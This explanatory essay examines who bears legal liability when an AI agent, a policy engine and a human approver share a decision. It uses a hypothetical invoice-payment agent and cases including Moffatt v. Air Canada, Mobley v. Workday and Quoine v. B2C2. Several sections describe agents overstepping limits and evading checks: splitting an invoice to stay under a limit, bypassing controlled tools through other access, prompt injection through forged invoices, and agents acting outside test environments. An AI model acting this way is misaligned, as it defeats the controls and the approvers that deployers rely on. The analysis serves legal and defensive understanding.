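# Who is liable when an AI agent, a rule-based guardrail and a human approver share a decision

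## How a model, a rule check and a human share one decision

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained on text to produce text, chooses what to do next and acts through other software, such as a database, an e-mail account or a payment system. Firms that give agents consequential work often require an action to pass software rules and get a person's approval before it takes effect. The model's proposal, the rule check and the human approval together make up the decision chain. When a bad action passes all three and someone loses money, who bears the loss depends on agency law, contract and payment law, product liability and negligence, much of which is older than the software.

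### A month of supplier payments

At a hypothetical company, an AI agent reads each supplier invoice, matches it to a purchase order and proposes a payment. Of its 10,000 proposals a month, 2%, or 200, are wrong because the amount is off, the invoice is a duplicate, or the bank account belongs to someone other than the supplier. The policy check blocks 80% of the wrong proposals. The other 40 go to an employee in the accounts department, who stops half. The company pays the remaining 20, losing an average of $5,000 on each, or $100,000 a month.

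These figures are invented, but real checks also miss violations. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* that their control software intervened on 94.8% of the events that violated policy, so about one in twenty got past it.

Multiplying the 10,000 payments by the three rates gives 20 wrong payments a month (10,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.50). Without the policy check, an approver who still stopped half would let 100 wrong payments through, at $500,000 a month. Without the approver, 40 would go through, at $200,000. If any one stage made no errors, the loss would be zero, so each stage can be blamed for all of it. The approver's rate is also the most likely of the three to change. If the check blocks no correct payments and sends everything it does not block to the approver, the 40 wrong payments are mixed in with 9,800 correct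 ones, about one in 246.

### What goes in, what comes out, who controls it

The model receives the user's request, the application builder's standing instructions and whatever the agent has read, here the invoice. It outputs a tool call, which names a function and the values to run it with, for instance "transfer funds" with a source account, a destination account and an amount. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. The invoice can also contain instructions that steer the model, an attack known as prompt injection. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) concludes that the model's choice of tool, values and destination "cannot be trusted on its own". The developer influences this stage through training,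 and the application builder through instructions and tools. The tool call is a proposal and has no effect until something executes it. In the architecture that Sharma and Shah (2026) describe in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, plans likewise carry no authority to execute.

The policy check takes that tool call and facts about the caller as input. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* describes an input containing the organisation, the caller's role and identity, the tool, its values, the destination and a few counters of recent calls. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, studies a commercial engine, Oathpost, that returns one of three answers. ALLOW lets the call run, DENY stops it, and REQUIRE_APPROVAL holds it until a person approves it. Before returning an answer, the engine records the input, the result of every rule and the version of the policy. This record is a large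 part of an audit trail, but Shaw stresses that it lists only decisions, so a recorded ALLOW does not prove that the payment went out.

The check sits outside the model because the model may not follow its instructions. Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an April 2026 post about a toolkit for controlling agents' tool calls, describes a 60-prompt test that relied on safety instructions alone. More than one in four of the adversarial attempts succeeded. The deployer normally controls the rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, advertises in its 2026 announcement *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* that security, compliance and operations teams can set the rules without changing the agent's code.

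The policy check determines which requests reach the human approver, who approves, rejects or sometimes edits them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes a common order in which rules that forbid actions apply first, rules that automatically allow low-risk actions apply next, and a person reviews whatever remains. A well-built approval covers only one action. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if someone approved a sale of the same number of shares in the same stock within the previous hour. The approver controls only the answer, while the deployer chooses the approver and sets the workload.

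### Why a deterministic check can still be wrong

Policy checks are deterministic, so the same input and the same version of the rules always produce the same answer. That answer can still be wrong. Because the check is consistent, a gap in the rules lets through every payment of the same kind until someone closes it.

The check can also apply a correct rule to a false fact. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives a rule that grants a bulk discount to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, but the quantity comes from the model's tool call. If the model writes 50 when a platinum customer asked for 5, the rule still grants the discount.

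Supplier payments have the same weakness. Suppose the rule allows up to $5,000 to any supplier on an approved list, and a forged invoice gives an approved supplier's name with a fraudster's account number. The model copies both into the tool call. The name and amount pass the check, so the money goes to the fraudster. A better rule checks the account number against something the model did not write. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example in which the engine permits a transfer only if a lookup tool returned the same account earlier in the session. That rule would block the forged number, but not a wrong number already in the company's supplier records.

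### Four routes to harm

*The rules do not cover the case.* When no rule applies, AWS's engine denies the action. The engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) allows it, so any case its rule-writers did not foresee goes through. Denying by default does not help when each step is permitted and only the combination does damage. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a database read followed by an e-mail to an outsider, where neither step alone reveals a leak. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its toolkit did not yet connect sequences of individually allowed calls. In the payment example, an agent could split a $12,000 invoice into three transfers of $4,000 and stay under a $5,000 limit each time. A rule that adds up recent transfers would catch this. AWS offers one but warns that the total covers only a single session and that the caller can start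 a new session.

*Someone has misconfigured the rules.* Here the company meant to cover the case and failed. AWS gives an example of an edit that looks stricter but loosens the rule. The old rule blocked bulk discounts on limited-edition goods, and the new one blocks them only for limited-edition orders above 200 units, so an order for 73 units now gets the discount. AWS's analysis software flags such changes, but it cannot detect that an official who typed a limit of $50,000 meant $5,000.

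The settings around the rules matter as much as the rules themselves. Oathpost has an "observe" mode for trying out a policy, which lets calls run even if the rules would deny them. If a company forgets to switch it off, it ends up with a record that its own rules would have stopped the payment. According to Shaw, when the engine crashes or does not reply, the default is to let the call run and log an alert, although the product's documentation recommends refusing the call for every role whose rules are meant to bind.

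*The approver consents to a bad action.* The request may have too little detail to reveal the problem, or it may be the two-hundredth that day. Huang and Zhou call the effect of too many requests "approval fatigue", in which people click approve by reflex. Sometimes no person reviews the action at all. In *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026), the agent pauses before a sensitive step until it has explicit approval, "or automatic approval, if configured". An approver can also give up later decisions. The engine in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* offers the choice "Always allow this pattern", which writes a permanent exception into the rules. And one person may be able to satisfy a rule that requires two approvals, because the counting function in AWS's rule language counts events regardless of who caused them.

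*The agent holds access that avoids the check.* A policy engine checks only the traffic that passes through it. If the payment agent also has the password to the company's online bank, or a browser that is already logged in, it can pay without a tool call reaching the rules. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that can run code and writes its own function for sending e-mail, bypassing the e-mail tool that the company controls. In most of these designs, the policy check also triggers the request for human approval, so a payment that avoids the check avoids the approver too. Neither the 80% nor the 50% in the example applies to such payments, and they would come on top of the 20.

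### The parties and what each can change

| Party | In the payment example | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model that reads the invoices | How often proposals are wrong, and how easily planted text steers the model |
| Application builder | Turns the model into an invoice agent | Instructions, tools, built-in guardrails, the content of the approval screen |
| Guardrail vendor | Supplies the policy engine | What the rules can express, the default settings, the engine's behaviour in a crash |
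| Deployer | Runs the agent and pays the suppliers | The rules in force, the agent's access, the choice and workload of approvers |
| Approver | Works in the accounts department | Consent to each payment that arrives for approval |
| User | Gives the agent its tasks | The request and the documents behind a proposal |
| Third party | A supplier, or the victim of a misdirected payment | No stage directly, though a supplier's invoice enters the model's input |

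One firm can hold several of these roles. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, distinguishes model developers, platform providers, tool providers, application developers, deployers and end users, and notes that a company that builds and runs its own agent is both application developer and deployer. Combining roles makes the legal question easier because fewer firms can dispute who is liable. In Oathpost, where the roles are split, the vendor chose a default for the crash setting that its own documentation advises against for binding rules, and the deployer could have overridden it by changing that one setting. Each can argue that the other was better placed to prevent the loss.

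### Legal terms

A contract is an agreement that courts enforce. A party that breaks it must normally compensate the other side for the loss, within any limits the contract sets. In the payment example, the company has contracts with its suppliers, its bank, the application builder and the guardrail vendor. If the company pays a fraudster, it generally still owes the real supplier.

Tort is the law of civil wrongs that do not depend on a contract. Civil-law countries such as France and Germany have their own versions, often called delict or non-contractual liability. Tort matters most to third parties who have no contract with the firm that caused the harm.

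Negligence is the most common tort. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have taken, and caused damage as a result. A wrong payment alone does not establish negligence, so the dispute would be over whether a reasonable company would have let an agent pay into an account number that nobody had compared with the company's records.

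Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness but must still prove harm and causation. In a product liability claim, they must also prove that the product was defective.

Causation usually requires that the loss would not have happened but for the defendant's act or omission, and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to attach liability. American lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. In the payment example, the but-for test does not distinguish between the model, the rule check and the human, because a correct proposal, a block or a refusal would have prevented each of the 20 losses.

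The test is harder to apply when the complaint is that a stage should have been better, rather than perfect. Suppose a reasonable policy check would have blocked 90% of the wrong payments instead of 80%. Then 20 would have reached the approver instead of 40 and, at the same approval rate, the company would have paid 10 instead of 20. Half the losses were avoidable, but these figures don't show which ones. Because the policy check is deterministic, an expert can run the better rules on the recorded inputs and list the payments they would have blocked. Nobody can do this as confidently for the model, whose output varies between runs, or for a tired employee.

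Legal liability means that a court can order a person or firm to pay, whereas responsibility within an organisation depends on whose job something was. When IMDA writes that deploying organisations and the people who oversee agents "remain accountable", it is giving management advice, and its suggested division of work among executives, product teams, security staff and users does not bind courts. Either kind of responsibility can exist without the other. A company may discipline the employee who approved a forged invoice even though the supplier would never sue that employee, and it may have to pay the supplier even though everyone inside did their assigned job.

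## When the firm that deploys an agent answers for it

An unpaid supplier or a customer misinformed by a chatbot usually knows only one firm in the decision chain, the deployer, so the claim starts there. The deployer may argue that the software acted by itself, but that argument has failed in the best-known cases. Courts have held deployers liable on different grounds, which affect what the claimant has to prove. Much of the reasoning borrows from agency law, the rules on when one person's acts count as another's.

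### Agency between people

American courts take much of their agency law from the Restatement (Third) of Agency. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published it in 2006. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they cite it often. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) goes through many of the Restatement's rules and asks how far they suit AI.

Suppose the company in the payment example still paid its suppliers through a clerk. She becomes the company's agent when the company shows that it wants her to act on its behalf and under its control, and she agrees. Nobody has to sign anything or use the word "agent".

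Her *actual authority* covers what she reasonably believes the company wants her to do, given what it has told and shown her. If it told her to pay approved suppliers up to $5,000, she may pay $4,000 but not $12,000. She may also write to a supplier about a missing order number, because her authority includes the steps that the job requires. Instructions always leave gaps, and she has to fill them by reasonably interpreting what the company wants.

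*Apparent authority* arises when a company's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that someone can act for it. If the company calls a clerk its head of supplier payments, a supplier may reasonably conclude that she can agree to a later payment date. The company then has to honour the date she agrees to, even if an internal memo reserved such decisions for the finance director. The clerk's own assurance that she has authority is not enough.

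Authority matters most for contracts. When the clerk harms somebody, the company may be liable because it authorised the wrongful act, approved it afterwards, or was careless in choosing, training or supervising her. If she is an employee, meaning that the company controls how she does her work, the company is also liable for any tort she commits in the course of her job, even if it did nothing wrong itself. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*. It does not cover an employee acting entirely on her own business, and it generally does not cover independent contractors.

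### Why software is an instrument

Only a person in the legal sense can be a principal or an agent. That includes individuals, organisations, governments and anything else that can hold rights and incur obligations. An AI model can do neither, so it cannot consent to a task, owe the company loyalty or pay damages. A comment to the Restatement describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool.

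Treating the payment agent as the company's tool is mostly bad for the company that deploys it. A transfer the agent sends is then attributed to the company, just as a letter from the company's printer would be. This attribution doesn't require a finding that the software had authority.

The instrument view can also disadvantage the claimant. An employer is liable for a clerk's carelessness even when the employer is not at fault. But a program cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a person it harms ordinarily has to show that the company was careless in setting it up or supervising it. Taken literally, the instrument view would let a company avoid no-fault liability by replacing the clerk with software.

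The human approver closes part of this gap. Under the old rule, the company is liable for the negligence of the accounts employee who approves payments. The gap remains for payments that go out without review, because no employee approves them.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said a traveller could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. It linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out refunds for trips already taken. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back, then applied for the refund, but Air Canada refused.

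In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body, ruled for Moffatt. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the submission remarkable. The phrase is Rivers's summary of the argument, though commentators often attribute it to the airline.

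Calling the chatbot an agent would not have helped the airline. A human representative who answers customers' questions about fares is doing her job, and her employer is liable for what she tells them. To escape liability, Air Canada needed the chatbot to be a person unconnected with the airline. Rivers treated it as part of the website, and the airline was responsible for everything on its website. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) gives a policy reason for the same result. If firms could disown their software, AI would be cheaper than staff and would also free them from liability for its mistakes.

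Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so besides attributing the chatbot's statement to Air Canada, he had to show that it was false and careless, and that he reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded him C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

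The decision does not bind American courts. In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) call it a straightforward consumer dispute that shows how hard it is for an organisation to distance itself from its chatbot. The decision's reasoning applies only partly to the payment agent. Suppose the agent e-mails a supplier that it has paid an invoice, but the money has gone to a fraudster, and the supplier ships the next order because of the e-mail. The false statement is the company's, but the supplier could have checked its own bank account, so its reliance is harder to defend than Moffatt's.

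### Google's summaries and the user who could have checked

On 28 May 2026, a Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop making false statements about two publishing companies. When a user typed in one company's name, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI summary that followed began with "yes" and described subscription traps and dubious business practices. The model had mixed up the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection. The publishers complained on 2 February, but a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

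Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, and that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court rejected the first argument because the summary was newly worded and made claims that appeared in none of the sources, and because Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence how it worked. It rejected the second because a publisher is liable for a false headline even if the article inside would correct it. The feature would also lose much of the usefulness that Google claimed for it if users had to check every summary link by link.

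In *Moffatt*, the person who lost money could have checked the information. In the Munich case, users could check it, but the harm fell on the publishers, who could not sue the linked websites because those sites had not made the false statements. A deployer that points to its human approver is in a similar position to Google, because an employee's chance to catch the error does not help an outsider whom nobody consulted.

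Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary and the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction, which German law allows without proof of fault, so the court did not decide whether Google had been careless or owed damages. Because the publishers had complained, the court also left open whether a duty to check begins only with a complaint. Google told Xpert.Digital (2026) in June that it intended to appeal.

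Google also trained the model, built the feature and ran it. With a payment agent, one firm deploys the tool and another develops and controls the model. Some of the court's reasons for holding Google liable would then apply to the deployer and others to the developer.

According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the court held Google responsible for the text but gave AI-generated opinions weaker free-speech protection. The judges reasoned that such an opinion is "the result of an algorithm" and not anyone's conviction.

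Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court hearing a trademark dispute declined to treat a Google summary as Google's own advertising. The summary listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes, largely kept to the search results below it and linked each statement to one of them. In *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), the German law firm SKW Schwarz reconciles the two rulings by asking whether a reasonable user would take the output for the provider's own statement. On that test, a payment agent's message that an invoice "has been paid" counts as the company's own statement, but a supplier's document that the agent forwards unchanged probably does not.

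### A vendor as the employers' agent

*Mobley v. Workday* raises the question of whether the software's supplier can be a legal agent. Workday is a company, so the legal definition of an agent does not exclude it.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at firms that screened applicants with Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in a federal court in California in 2023. The federal laws against job discrimination based on race, age and disability apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents.

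In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley's case against Workday continue. She reasoned that employers traditionally decide which applicants to reject, so if they handed that job to Workday, as Mobley alleged, Workday was acting as their agent and could itself be liable. She distinguished software that takes part in the decision from a spreadsheet or e-mail program that only applies the employer's own criteria. She dismissed a separate theory that Workday was an "employment agency".

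In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action that applicants aged 40 or over could join. In July 2025 she extended it to applicants whom employers had screened with HiredScore, another Workday product. Neither order decided whether the software had disadvantaged anyone, and Workday denies that it did.

Agency usually makes the principal liable for the agent. Here it exposes the agent to liability, and the employers may be liable as well. The theory depends on the wording of discrimination statutes, so a supplier whose payment was misdirected could not simply use it against the application builder. Judge Lin's distinction is still useful for the decision chain. A vendor whose model assesses whether invoices look genuine takes part in the decision, while a guardrail vendor whose engine applies the company's own $5,000 limit is closer to a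 supplier of spreadsheet software.

### Blaming the machine in California

Under California's AB 316, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This wording covers developers, application builders and deployers.

The law is narrower than it may sound. As Lee and colleagues point out, it does not create strict liability and it leaves other defences in place. Suppose a supplier sues the company in California because a payment meant for the supplier went to a fraudster:

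- On causation, the company could argue that the loss would have happened without AI, for instance because the fraudster had already changed the account number in the company's records and any clerk would have used it.
- On foreseeability, it could argue that no reasonable firm would have expected this kind of attack.
- On comparative fault, which reduces damages by the claimant's share of the blame, it could show that the supplier had let a criminal take over its mailbox and send the forged invoice from it.

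Foreseeability will probably cause the most trouble. A developer is barred from arguing that the model acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have predicted what the model would do. When a model's output varies between runs, the two arguments are nearly the same. Kolt questions whether a foreseeability limit suits AI agents at all. If courts apply the limit generously, developers could use it to revive much of the barred defence.

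Defendants may still blame one another. The deployer can argue that the application builder hid the account number on the approval screen, and the builder can argue that the deployer never set a rule to check it. The law firm Baker McKenzie therefore advises companies along the supply chain to document who is responsible for what.

### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, takes a similar view but does not want new legislation yet. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson objected to describing AI agents as people because he thinks it helps companies avoid liability for outcomes they caused. Zweifel-Keegan quotes his comparison in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*: "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the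 tool.

He also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that firms now face a de facto federal standard for detailed logs, but this is a columnist's interpretation, and the FTC has issued no such rule.

Within days, press reports said that the FTC had opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The investigation followed incidents in which AI agents acted outside the test environments meant to contain them. The chairman's remarks do not bind courts, and the FTC can investigate a company without finding that it broke the law.

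Ferguson's comparison works well for a payment agent that pays the invoice it was told to pay, but less well for one that splits a $12,000 invoice to get under the $5,000 limit. The company told the agent to pay suppliers, but by setting the limit it also told the agent not to split invoices this way.

### Whether agency law's tools fit

Kolt uses agency law to identify what goes wrong when people delegate, rather than asking courts to apply it directly to AI, and he argues that its remedies suit software badly. The fear of losing a job, which gives a clerk a reason to take care, doesn't apply to the model. Human agents often fail because their interests differ from the principal's, but the model more often fails because it cannot do the task, and a bonus would not help it recognise a forged account number. Supervision also has limits, since the approver in the payment example can face 9,840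 requests a month.

Kolt also sees a danger in applying the liability rules mechanically. He quotes the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, who observes that a principal's liability tends to grow with its control over the agent. A company might therefore owe less if it removed the approval step and let the agent act unsupervised. Kolt would instead consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. In the payment example, that is first the company, which could have checked the account number against its records. It is also the developer, which could have made the model harder to fool and may have more money. These criteria help identify who should be liable, but not how to divide the loss between them.

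Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, share the doubt about treating software like a human agent but are more confident about engineering. They read agency law as a list of harms and look for technical ways to avoid them. Their main example is the API, the interface one program uses to request something from another. If the bank's interface rejects payments to any account that is not on an approved list, the model cannot pay a fraudster's account, even if a forged invoice misleads it into trying. This is a stricter limit than any instruction could place on a clerk. They would also train models to respect duties such as loyalty, and have agents explain themselves in ways that let users prevent an action as well as reverse it.

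However, the bank's interface has the same gaps as any policy check. When it fails, somebody still has to bear the loss, and better engineering does not determine who.

In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025) questions whether the deployer is the only principal. She argues that developers, whom she calls "shadow principals", have persistent and extensive influence over what an agent does while it appears to act for its user. A developer's model update might raise the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 4%. If the other stages perform as before, the company would then make 40 wrong payments a month instead of 20 and lose $200,000 instead of $100,000, although it had changed nothing.

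Agency law already recognises co-principals, who jointly appoint one agent. But the developer in this example never appointed anyone to pay this company's suppliers and does not know that the invoices exist. It slightly influences every payment without deciding any, while the company wrote the rules that let the forged number through. Lee would adapt agency law to such cases rather than abandon it. Her argument is strongest where the developer changes the model without telling the deployer, because the deployer has no reason to tighten its own checks.

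### Carelessness and intent without a person

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin most directly address the gap left when software replaces a clerk. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), they describe AI programs as agents that have no intentions but create risks for people. The law can ascribe intentions to these programs or apply an objective standard, usually reasonableness. In a passage that Kolt quotes, they insist that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

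In the forged invoice case, a court would ask whether a reasonable clerk would have paid into a new account without calling the supplier. If not, the company has fallen short of that standard, and nobody has to investigate what information the model had. This restores much of the legal protection the claimant lost when the company replaced the clerk.

The standard is harder to apply to the whole month. The company makes 20 wrong payments out of 10,000, or 0.2%. If its former clerks got 0.5% wrong, the new system makes fewer mistakes overall, but some of the 20 may be mistakes that no clerk would have made. A court would probably find against the company if it looked at one of those payments, but might not if it looked at the system as a whole. Negligence cases usually concern a particular loss, which favours the claimant.

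Gervais and Nay (2026) develop the idea of ascribed intent in *The Phantom Agent*. They argue that intent in law has never depended only on what someone was thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm even though the seller said he had been joking, because his words and conduct had looked serious. Courts also convict corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay argue that a court can likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to a human or corporate principal, without making the system a legal person.

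Lee and colleagues propose five factors: how far the system acted on its own initiative, how persistently it pursued a goal, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how opaque it was, and where the deployer used it. They caution that no court has yet adopted these factors as a test.

The agent that splits the $12,000 invoice would score high on initiative and persistence, so a court could treat the evasion as deliberate. The court would still have to decide whose intention this was, because the factors do not identify the principal. It would be odd to find that the company meant to evade its own limit, and the developer did not know about the limit.

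That is a serious problem where a statute requires intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee in 2026 that hacking laws are poorly equipped to cover AI agents. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ohm's example was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal statute also at issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. The Act requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Mobley also had difficulty with intent. In 2024 Judge Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him continue with claims about the software's effects, which don't require him to prove that anyone at Workday meant to exclude him.

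## Purchases and contracts made by AI agents

Suppose the company in the payment example also lets an agent order office supplies, up to $5,000 an order. The agent finds a web shop, fills a basket, accepts the shop's conditions of sale and pays. The company normally owes the price even if nobody there has read the conditions or heard of the shop.

### How a contract binds someone who never saw its terms

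Courts do not require people to read a contract to be bound by it. They ask what a party's words and conduct would convey to a reasonable person on the other side. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, the seller had to sell his farm even though he said he had been joking. Similarly, someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has usually accepted them. When an AI agent makes the purchase, software does the clicking. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999 addresses contracts formed this way.

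The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model law for the states. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. It works alongside the federal E-SIGN Act and the Uniform Commercial Code, the states' shared code of commercial law. UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer that agreement from the circumstances.

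The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts or responds "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, the official comment treats such a program as its user's tool, as the Restatement does. UETA's drafters were thinking of preset programs, such as a carmaker's computer that orders parts when stocks run low. They also foresaw software that could "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition when such software arrived.

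Under the West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-14. Automated transaction*, two programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". A program and a person can also form one if the person is free to refuse and has reason to know that going ahead will complete the deal. The Maine Legislature's *§9414. Automated transaction*, the same rule in another state, leaves the terms to whatever law governs the contract, so an unfair clause in the shop's conditions can be challenged as it could be in a paper contract.

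A shop also has to show whose contract it is. Under section 9, an electronic record or signature is attributed to a person if it was "the act of the person", and the shop can prove this in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. Under the comment to that section, the acts of a person's electronic agent count as that person's acts. One of the comment's examples is a computer that is programmed to reorder goods within particular parameters and sends a purchase order in its owner's name.

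If an employee approves each order before it goes out, the company depends less on these rules, because its side of the deal is an ordinary purchase by an employee. It can hardly argue that nobody there agreed. Section 14 still covers the deal, because UETA treats a transaction as automated even if only the shop's side runs without human review.

E-SIGN, the federal statute of 2000, prevents a contract from being denied legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to form it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't define when an action is attributable, so a court has to apply section 9 of UETA or, in New York, that state's own law. Attribution will be easy in most cases, because the company set up the agent and gave it an account and a card. It is harder when a criminal has taken over the agent or when the agent has exceeded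 its limits.

### The wrong item, within the limit

The company needs toner. Its agent orders 40 cartridges at $90 each, $3,600 in all, for a printer the company does not own. The policy check allows the order because it is below $5,000 and the shop is on the approved list.

The order is the company's act under section 9 of UETA, so the company needs a rule that lets it undo a mistake. Section 10 has two that might help. If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, such as a confirmation code for unusual quantities, and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel an order if the procedure would have caught the error. An individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's software can also cancel if the software gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly, return the goods, and not have benefited from them.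 A shop cannot exclude this right by contract, but it can avoid such cancellations by showing a confirmation page.

Neither rule applies to the toner order, because the company and the shop had not agreed on a procedure and the right to cancel covers only human errors. The official comment treats a mistake by software as a system error, which falls under the general law of mistake. A buyer therefore loses some protection by automating, since a person who ordered 400 cartridges instead of 40 on a page with no confirmation step could use the right to cancel, but it would not cover the same mistake by an AI agent.

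A shopper who mistypes an instruction to her own agent has a similar problem, because she did not make the mistake while using the shop's software. The rule fits well if the agent she instructs belongs to the shop, as some retailers' chatbots do.

Under the general American law of mistake, a buyer who was the only mistaken party can cancel the contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and made the deal materially worse for the buyer, and if the buyer did not bear the risk. The buyer must also show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, or that the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. The shop had no reason to know which printers the company owns. A court could also find that a company accepts the risk of a bad choice when it lets software choose its toner. The company must therefore pay the $3,600, unless the shop's returns policy lets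 it send the toner back. A consumer in the EU, however, can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason.

### The order above the limit

Now suppose the agent orders 400 of the right cartridges for $36,000. Someone wrote the $5,000 limit into the model's instructions but not into the policy check, so nothing stops the order.

If a clerk had placed the order, the shop would have had to rely on apparent authority, but it does not need that doctrine if the AI agent is a mere instrument. The company's best reply is that section 9 still requires an act of the company, and that the comment's example is a computer ordering within its parameters. The company could argue that an order outside those parameters was not its act.

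The argument is weak against a shop that didn't know about the limit. The company chose the agent, gave it the means to pay and could have enforced the limit in software. But Section 9 lets a court consider the context when deciding what effect an order has, and under the law of mistake, it matters what the seller had reason to know. If the company had bought about 40 cartridges a quarter for years, an order for 400 might reasonably have prompted the shop to check. If the order had included the limit, the shop could not plausibly claim that it relied on the agent's power to exceed it.

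### Quoine v. B2C2

The leading decision on mistaken contracts between programs comes from Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices without human involvement. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that supplied most of the orders on its own market. That left too few orders for B2C2's program to calculate a price, so it used one its designer had set for such conditions, 10 bitcoin for one ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

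Quoine's software then flagged two customers who had traded with borrowed money as no longer having enough collateral. It closed their positions by buying ether at the best price available, which was B2C2's. In 13 trades B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, some 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the trades were void or voidable for mistake.

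A contract can fail for a one-sided mistake if the other side knew of it. When B2C2's trades took place, no human on either side knew about them. In 2020 a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore considered what B2C2's programmer had known, because both sides' programs were deterministic and did only what their programmers had laid down. The judges asked whether, at any time from writing the program to the trades, he had known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he had meant to take advantage of that. They found that he had chosen the price to protect B2C2 if the market data failed, and had not planned to exploit anyone's error. The majority also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would operate, rather than about a term of the contract, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

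Jonathan Mance, the only dissenting judge, would have allowed the reversal. He thought the court should ask how a reasonable trader who learned of the trades would have seen them, and that any such trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong.

### When nobody wrote the output

Suppose a shop accidentally lists $1,200 laptops at $12, and the company's agent orders 200 of them. Under the majority's approach in *Quoine*, a court would look at what the programmer knew. The programmer in *Quoine* had picked the number 10 himself, so the court could ask him why. Here, the developer trained the model months earlier and has never heard of the shop, the application builder wrote instructions about finding good prices, and the company asked for laptops. None of them foresaw the mispriced listing, and no line of code contains the decision to buy.

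If a court applied the test literally, a firm could profit greatly from other people's errors by using a model whose decisions nobody can predict. If the audit trail showed that the model had written that the price looked like an error and recommended ordering quickly, a court would be tempted to count that as knowledge. But it would have to explain whose knowledge it was, and a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its output. Mance's approach avoids this difficulty because any reasonable buyer would know that new laptops do not cost $12. It resembles the objective standard that Ayres and Balkin propose for carelessness.

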